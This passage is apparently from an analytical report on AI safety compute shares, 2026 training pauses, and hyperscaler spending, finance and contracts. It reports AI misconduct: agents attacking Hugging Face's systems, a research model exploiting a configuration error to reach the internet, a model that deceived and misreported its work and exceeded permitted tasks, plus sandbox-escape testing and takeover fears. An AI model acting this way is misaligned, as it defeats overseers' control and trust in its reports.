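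Devoting a third of research compute to safety would slow other research less than it might seem. If Anthropic raised safety's share from 6% to a third, the share left for other research would fall from 94% to 67%, a cut of 29%. Anthropic's compute spending has recently doubled about every six months. At that rate, other research would regain its earlier level of compute in about three months, although it would still have less than if safety's share had stayed at 6%.

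A third of each year's budget would also grow with the budget, unlike the fixed amount of compute that OpenAI promised in 2023.

One objection is that safety research may not need a third. According to Infobae, Anthropic says this research usually needs less compute than training very large frontier models. A team that studies a small model or writes a test for dangerous behaviour may have little use for thousands more chips.

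However, researchers choose projects that fit the compute they expect to get. A lack of compute reportedly blocked the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas, so low compute use can result from small budgets as well as small needs. Safety research may also need more compute as AI agents do more of the work, because a lab can then turn compute directly into research.

Trained people may be the scarcer input. To reach a third in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have needed to spend another $2.8 billion on safety. At $1 million a year each, that would pay about 5,600 people for six months, 15 times as many as Glass.ai found working on safety at four companies. Most of the money would have to go on compute, and extra compute achieves less when the number of researchers stays the same. Raising safety from 6% to a third of research compute gives its researchers 5.6 times as much. In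 the model of AI research by Greenblatt, where progress depends on compute to the power of 0.45, that yields:

5.6^0.45 = 2.2 times as much progress

This limit is real but not a strong argument for leaving safety at 6%, since doubling safety progress could be well worth three months of growth in compute. A developer could also move capability researchers to safety, because many already know how to train and test large models, and a budget share covers salaries as well as chips. The shortage is a better reason to raise the share over a few years than to give up on a target.

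Work that serves both safety and product goals is a harder problem. A lab could meet a minimum safety share largely by counting alignment research it already wanted to do to improve its products, or by relabelling other projects. A team making a coding agent more reliable might describe its work as safety research, sometimes correctly.

Dean and Larsen count all work that mixes safety and capabilities as capabilities research. This strict rule would discourage alignment research with commercial benefits, which is the kind a company under pressure to make money is most likely to fund.

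Dean and Larsen would limit capabilities research rather than set a share for safety. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They do not think this would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on stronger rules.

A cap does not guarantee any increase in safety research, and it still requires a boundary between safety and capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield suggest that if auditors find the boundary too hard to apply, a simpler rule could count narrow safety work toward the cap. Safety and capabilities research would then compete for the same limited compute. That would make cheating harder, but a lab might respond by cutting its safety research.

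### Gan's model of who gives up compute

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so more compute for safety leaves less for the other two. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts.

In Gan's baseline, 50% of the lab's compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Gan assumed these shares. Total compute doubles every six months. The takeoff takes 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 75%. Gan took the takeoff length and this probability from an example by the AI Futures Project.

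The speed of capabilities progress depends on the square root of the compute used for capability research. If the lab halves that research's share of its compute, progress at any given moment is 71% as fast as it would otherwise be. The takeoff then lasts 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is shorter than the 71% figure alone would imply because the lab's total compute keeps growing.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab learns something just by studying the models it has released. The other half depends on safety's share of compute:

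speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

At a 5% safety share, eight months of learning halve all later danger. At 14.8%, learning is 1.36 times as fast, so this takes about six months.

Half of the danger in the baseline builds up with time, because a capable model has more chances to escape control the longer the lab runs it. The other half comes with each gain in capability, however quickly the lab makes it. Slowing capability research therefore gives safety research more time before each advance but also prolongs exposure to the first kind of danger. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total danger over the takeoff, so a probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39.

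Gan then looks for the split of compute that minimises the risk under two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose only a certain amount of service. In the main case they can lose 11.5% of the value they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. The value of the service depends on the square root of customers' compute, so if customers alone pay:

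√(customer share ÷ 45%) = 1 − 0.115

This gives customers 35.2% of all compute and leaves 14.8% for safety. With these shares held constant, the risk falls from 75% to 57.7%.

Doing more of the safety work early lowers the risk to 51% with the same loss to customers. The lab starts by using more than a third of its compute for safety and cuts that share in steps to 5% by the time capabilities are halfway to the end point. Safety knowledge gained early reduces more of the danger still to come, and customers lose less from safety work done while models are weaker and total compute is smaller. A simpler plan, which starts at 25.8% and later drops to 5%, lowers the risk to 52.1%.

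Larger sacrifices by customers reduce the risk further, though with diminishing returns:

| Service value customers give up | Safety share, if constant | Risk with a constant share | Risk with more safety early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 75% | – |
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 30.7% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| 69.1% | 45.7% | 31.2% | 30.0% |

The proposal for a third fits between the second and third rows if it means a third of research compute and the extra compute for safety comes from serving customers. Safety would get 25% of all compute, capability research 50% and customers 25%. Customers would lose about a quarter of the value of their service, and the risk would be between 41% and 58% with a constant share. But the model does not determine the right share, because somebody still has to decide how much service customers should give up.

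### When customers or capability research should pay

If a lab takes compute for safety work from its customers, they lose some service immediately. Taking it from capability research delays better models, and also delays the point when the lab no longer needs that research and can give its compute to customers. Which loss is smaller therefore depends on how much of the freed compute customers could use after the takeoff.

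In the baseline with an 11.5% loss of service, if customers could use more than 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff, taking safety compute from them now reduces danger more per unit of lost service than taking it from capability research. If customers could use all the compute that capability research frees, their share would rise to 95%, and taking safety compute from them would reduce danger by about a third more per unit of lost service. If their share stayed at 45%, taking it from capability research would have an advantage of about the same size, and the lab should do that instead.

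Whether to take compute from research or from customers also depends on the size of the research budget. When capability research uses more than 64% of a lab's compute, cutting that share by one percentage point causes little delay, and taking compute from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much of the freed compute customers could use later. When research uses less than 42%, taking compute from customers sacrifices less, even if they could use none of the freed compute.

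Gan applies this to Anthropic, where at least 73% of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to things other than serving paying customers. At that share, extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the margin is smaller than it appears, because the 73% includes free access to Claude and safety research. Excluding free access leaves at least 66%, and removing the 6% of research compute that went to safety leaves about 62%, just below the 64% threshold. The true figure could be on either side of the threshold, since the 66% is a minimum but includes all internal use of Claude. At 62%, taking compute from customers would be cheaper only if they could quickly use nearly all the compute that ending capability research would free.

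### How much depends on the calibration

The fall from 75% to 51% results from the numbers Gan put into the model and is not an estimate of real risk. If the starting risk is 25%, the same plan reduces it to 14%. In both cases, the total danger H falls by just under half.

That reduction depends on how productive safety research is. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, a judgement taken from the AI Futures Project's example, and set the productivity of safety research to match. In one pessimistic variant, safety research is less productive, its results lose value as models become stronger, and some of it speeds up capabilities. A plan with constant shares and the same limit on lost service then leaves the risk at 98%.

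The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, which could happen if highly capable AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. If the danger continues, the same plan leaves the risk above 99%.

Gan's results support fixed shares more than the objections to the one-third proposal might suggest. Gan tested ten variants in which safety research does not improve capabilities, with different assumptions about how well it works. At the 11.5% limit, a constant split chosen without knowing which variant was true came within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant split for that variant. When safety research also improved capabilities and customers could use all the freed compute, the gap rose to as much as 5.9 points. On these numbers, a regulator setting a fixed share would gain more from learning how much safety research improves capabilities than from learning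 exactly how well it works.

The model includes only one lab and represents rivals only through the 12-month limit on delays. Its results therefore do not cover cases where one developer moves compute to safety while its competitors put more into capabilities.

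## What safety warnings, money and supply have done to the pace of spending

None of the four best-known public warnings about AI since 2023 led to a visible cut in capital spending. Safety concerns delayed some training runs and model releases in 2026, but the companies kept building data centres. Shrinking free cash flow, nervous investors and late deliveries now look more likely than warnings to slow construction, though they have barely done so yet.

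### Four warnings and the spending plans that followed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed it. In October 2025 a Future of Life Institute statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

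The fourth warning came in September 2026 from the head of a frontier developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

| Warning | What it asked for | Next spending guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month pause in training the largest models | April 2023: Meta kept its forecast for the year at $30–33 billion |
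| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Global priority for the risk, with no specific measures | July 2023: Meta lowered its forecast to $27–30 billion |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Conditional ban on superintelligence | A week later: Alphabet raised its forecast from $85 billion to $91–93 billion |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Slower gains in capability, with outside checks | October 2026: the four largest companies' total went from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion |

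Amodei gave two reasons for the change of view. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems in July. Amodei worried that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

Other industry leaders quickly agreed. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the same idea for weeks, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company, wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, also lists Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as supporters. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days before the essay appeared.

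When Google and Microsoft reported their results six weeks later, each had a senior leader who had publicly supported slower AI development. Alphabet kept its 2026 guidance and repeated that spending would rise significantly in 2027. Microsoft cut its guidance by 3%, but blamed late deliveries. Platformonomics, which counts mentions of superintelligence on the companies' earnings calls, found none for Amazon or Alphabet in October.

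Timing alone cannot show whether a warning affected spending. Meta's cut in July 2023 came two months after the extinction statement, but Meta attributed it to savings, mainly on non-AI servers, and to projects slipping into 2024. Rising spending doesn't prove the warnings had no effect either, because the companies might have spent even more without them. Most of the spending also comes long after the decision to build, so an essay published in September could hardly affect construction spending in October.

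None of the four warnings called for less spending on data centres. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. A company could follow all three and still build as many data centres as before.

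Amodei also thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense at the time, because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks and researchers would have learned little from studying them. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more valuable now, because current models show many of the problems that researchers need to solve.

### Delays to training and releases

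OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed several training runs and releases, mostly since August 2026:

| Company | What it delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | About four months, February to June |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold for longer |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October |
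| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, November to January |

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and monitoring. It then kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

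The second pause followed another security failure in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and fixed the flaws they found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this pause lasted 11 days.

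OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes giving a false account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks for a better model. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

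These delays probably saved OpenAI little money. It planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or nearly $1 billion a week. A pause in training reduces that bill only if the cloud companies take the chips back, and OpenAI could use many of them for other research or to serve customers. Its overall spending accelerated in the second half of the year, when both pauses took place.

Some safety measures increase the demand for compute. OpenAI expanded its monitoring to cover more of its models' activity, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Help Net Security reports that this monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. At that rate, every $1 billion spent on monitored inference requires another $200 million for monitoring.

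### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

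Smaller research projects continue during the delay and will make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

Moving staff may matter more than the delay itself. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is transferring more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to alignment and related work. UA.News mentions dozens of others who had already moved. A hundred people is only about 2% of the roughly 5,300 Anthropic employed at the end of September, but the transfer could nearly double the company's safety staff if Glass.ai's count of 119 safety employees was about right.

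The AI Futures Project expects the delay to have little effect on AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that dangerous capabilities would arrive just two to three days later in the group's median modelling result. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is probably so small because researchers keep finding better methods during the delay, which they can use when the run starts.

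Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a new frontier model, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled the same idea:

| Measure | Delay according to Lifland | Delay according to Gould and Bostock |
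|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to AI that outperforms top experts | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | – | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 months to automated AI research, 3.5–5 months to AI that outperforms top experts | – |

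The waiting period has more effect than the pretraining delay because it applies repeatedly rather than once. It still adds much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI would improve itself, so if that model is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, both will be wrong in the same way.

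Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic's October prospectus supports the company's account, because it told investors about a delay of "more than a month" and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This earlier disclosure also means the announcement a month later was not entirely new. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

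The company's shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, so investors do not seem to have considered the delay expensive. The rise does not show that they welcomed it, because index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

These delays came after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promises to halt development, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted. Outsiders can see when a company breaks a promise to stop at a certain level of danger, but with a voluntary delay the company chooses when to stop and when its safeguards are good enough to continue. The blogger thezvi, who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, concluded that the company would give outside evaluators access on its own but would take further steps only if the whole industry did. The six-week delay goes a little beyond that, since Anthropic did not wait for its rivals.

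### When capital spending outgrows cash

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres with the cash from their businesses. Epoch AI fitted growth curves to the five companies' accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Cash from operations was growing by about 23% a year and cash capital expenditure by about 70%. Epoch expected the two curves to cross around the third quarter of 2026, at which point free cash flow would reach zero.

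If cash from operations starts at R times capital expenditure, the time until they meet is:

years to crossover = ln R ÷ ln(1.70 ÷ 1.23) = ln R ÷ 0.324

The third quarter of 2026 is 3.25 years after the start of the curves, which implies an R of about 2.9. This means the companies began the boom with almost three dollars of operating cash for every dollar they spent on property and equipment, so spending could grow much faster than cash for three years without the companies needing to borrow.

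Once capital spending overtakes the cash the companies generate, the shortfall grows quickly. Suppose they generate $100 and spend $100 in one year. A year later they would generate $123 and spend $170, a shortfall of $47. At the scale of Epoch's projection for 2026, about $770 billion, the shortfall would be roughly $360 billion. The companies would have to cover it by drawing on savings, borrowing or selling shares, or avoid it by cutting the growth of their capital spending from 70% to 23% a year.

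The crossover date is uncertain. Starting the cash-flow curve earlier moves it to anywhere between the second and fourth quarters of 2026. Adjusting for seasonal patterns delays it by about one quarter, partly because Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year. Epoch did not try to predict how much extra cash the new data centres would bring in.

Epoch's dates for individual companies were further apart. Oracle had already crossed over and Amazon was about to. Epoch expected Alphabet to follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which was sooner than Epoch expected for Alphabet and Meta. However, one quarter is weaker evidence than a trend, and Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall included a European fine and the cost of stockpiling its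 own AI chips for sale.

The four largest spenders still had free cash flow of $62 billion over a full year, according to Platformonomics, down from $151 billion three months earlier and $209 billion a year earlier. Another fall as large as the one in those three months would make it negative.

### Borrowing and the autumn sell-off

A company with negative free cash flow can keep building if others are willing to finance it. Several hyperscalers have issued shares or taken on debt to pay for data centres, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects to raise money when conditions are attractive, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off*. Andy Jassy told investors that Amazon could fund its plans. He added that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but the opportunity would not last that long.

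Outside partners can also pay most of the initial cost. Meta has a venture in Texas similar to its Louisiana one, and its rent there starts in 2028. The two ventures should cost $41 billion, of which Meta will contribute about $8 billion.

Developers depend on investors even more than the hyperscalers do, but Anthropic is not short of money. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its stock-market listing in November raised another $81.3 billion. Lenders still see some risk in the company. Its bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, and its riskier debt was yielding around 8.5%, according to thezvi.

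Companies also cut costs elsewhere. In the week it reported its October results, Microsoft offered buyouts to 60,000 employees, about a quarter of its workforce.

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026 and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters linked the fall to worries about how companies would finance AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow construction, but not to concerns about AI safety.

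Investors were already reacting to spending plans in October. Meta's shares fell after it announced more spending, while Microsoft's rose about 3% after it spent less than expected. Microsoft's cloud sales had also beaten forecasts, so lower spending was probably not the only reason for the rise.

The effect of the sell-off on construction is still unknown. The four largest companies issued their latest guidance before 5 November, and they usually give their first guidance for a new year in late January or early February. A lower share price does not directly reduce a company's cash, but it means the company raises less from each share it sells, and it may lead investors to demand restraint.

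### Late deliveries

Microsoft made its $5 billion cut in October because AI computing power that it rents from smaller cloud companies was late. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* reports that Hood expects this capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027 and spending to accelerate then. The $5 billion has therefore moved from one year to the next. Sales at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% in the quarter, which also makes a retreat from AI unlikely.

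Electricity shortages and local opposition have delayed some AI data centres. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large electricity users such as data centres, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports. The reforms could speed up construction or make it more expensive, depending on who has to pay for new power lines. Anthropic has promised to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades needed for its own data centres.

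A shortage slows building but does not necessarily lower spending. When memory ran short in 2026, the hyperscalers paid more for it and raised their budgets. When capacity arrives late, the year's total is lower, because companies do not pay for machines they have not received. Neither change in spending is strong evidence of how much the companies want to build.

### How contracts lock in future spending

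By the end of September 2026 Alphabet had promised to buy $924 billion of computing capacity, energy and stocks of equipment, according to its earnings call, as quoted by Platformonomics. It had another $152 billion in obligations, mostly leases on buildings and equipment it had not yet started to use.

The $924 billion is about 4.6 times Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026. Some of the contracts cover running costs such as energy, and the payments may be spread over a much longer period, so Alphabet has not necessarily fixed its data-centre budget for the next 4.6 years.

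Signed contracts limit how fast a company can cut its spending, and longer contracts delay the cuts further. Suppose a company plans to spend $200 billion next year and has already signed contracts for $150 billion of it. If its directors decide to halve the budget after a serious AI accident, they can cancel $50 billion at once. To cut the other $50 billion, they must pay penalties, renegotiate, or find someone else to take the equipment.

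Estimates of Anthropic's commitments vary widely because it blacked out the total in its public prospectus. IBTimes UK compares estimates by Reuters and MarketWatch, and thezvi quotes one from The Wall Street Journal:

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal | About $450 billion | Cloud contracts over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel |
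| Reuters | At least $518 billion | Expected spending over a decade, from an earlier confidential prospectus |
| MarketWatch | Up to $807 billion | Firm commitments plus spending that may or may not happen |

The Journal's total includes $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, all of which Anthropic must pay even if it does not use the machines. It also includes up to $86 billion for Nvidia chips from Nscale and Lambda. Those four amounts add up to $338 billion, so other cloud contracts presumably account for the remaining $110 billion or so. MarketWatch's higher figure is closer to the maximum Anthropic might spend than to the minimum it must pay. thezvi also puts the total at roughly $800 billion, and Stan puts it at $895 billion.

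How far Anthropic could slow down depends mostly on how much it must pay in any case. Reuters reported that this was about 80% of the $518 billion, or $414 billion, which averages $41 billion a year over ten years. Anthropic's compute bill was already running at about $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If the payments were spread evenly, the contracts would stop Anthropic from spending much less than it does now, but would not force it to spend more. But the payments are probably smaller at first and larger later.

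The $111 billion that Anthropic owes Google will help pay for machines that Google has promised to buy. Such chains of contracts make it harder for companies to pass a slowdown on to their suppliers, because they have already made commitments based on their customers' promises. In the third quarter, Microsoft received $10 billion, about 11% of its revenue, from its arrangements with OpenAI.

### Why the companies keep building

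Cloud companies mainly cite demand to explain their spending. Microsoft has been short of computing power for years, and Amazon CEO Andy Jassy thinks the company's cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He also says customers who buy AI services tend to buy more ordinary computing, so Amazon expects to earn money from both.

Executives also fear building too little more than building too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater. Rough numbers show when that is true. OpenAI paid about $13 billion per gigawatt for compute in 2025, and owning and running a gigawatt costs a cloud company about $8.5 billion a year, of which $0.6 billion is electricity. A gigawatt that stands idle for a year therefore costs its owner about $7.9 billion. A missing gigawatt costs it $4.5 billion in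 lost profit. Building makes sense if the probability p of finding a customer satisfies:

p × 4.5 > (1 − p) × 7.9, or p > 64%

If a shortage of capacity loses a cloud company only one year's profit, an idle data centre is the more expensive mistake. But a customer who cannot get capacity may sign a long contract with a competitor. If the company loses two years of profit, building makes sense at any probability of demand above 47%. The companies' argument depends on customers staying away once they have left, and on demand being strong enough that an empty data centre is unlikely.

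Competition gives AI developers a similar reason to continue. According to thezvi, Anthropic's business plan relies on using AI to improve AI, and the company warns in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. Amodei also believes that Anthropic can do more for safety as a leading company, because others copy the practices that help it attract staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

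Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a full pause. The first is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI before others do. This concern is mostly about China, whose models Amodei thinks are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind those of American companies. The other two reasons are that the benefits of AI are too great to give up and that companies can build it safely. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed companies could do so safely.

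In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that the United States has a larger lead than Amodei thinks and could slow China in other ways, such as stricter chip export controls. On that view, fear of China is a poor reason to avoid a pause at home. thezvi also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every country. If not, China cannot be the main objection. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks companies can build advanced AI safely, or of how Anthropic would notice if they couldn't.

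Lifland is less confident about America's lead but reaches a similar conclusion. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and that the United States is not nearly that far ahead, so it would need an agreement with China. Lifland wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that they are serious. If negotiations failed, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

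The disagreement is partly about what China would do during an American pause. If China kept going at full speed, it would soon close a lead of 6 to 12 months. If it negotiated instead, the pause could last much longer. Nobody has tried a pause, so both sides are relying on judgement.

A company can also accept the warnings and still argue that building data centres is not unsafe in itself, because the danger depends on what the chips are used to run. The same chips can serve customers, monitor AI agents or test new safety methods. Dean and Larsen's proposal to limit capabilities research relies on this, because it moves compute to other uses without restricting construction. On this view, the hyperscalers' spending after September 2026 was consistent with their leaders' support for pacing.

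That argument is sound but incomplete, because extra capacity makes a later speed-up easier. If developers stopped training frontier models for a year while the world's stock of AI chips kept growing at its 2026 rate, they would have about 2.6 times as much compute when they started again and could quickly make up much of the lost progress. A pause would therefore need rules for how training resumes as well as when it stops.

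Large commitments also give a company a financial reason to keep training new models. Anthropic must pay for its fixed contracts, and most of its revenue comes from its newest models. A company in that position can afford a six-week delay, but a delay of a year or two could leave it with the same bills and an ageing product, unless its competitors had also stopped.
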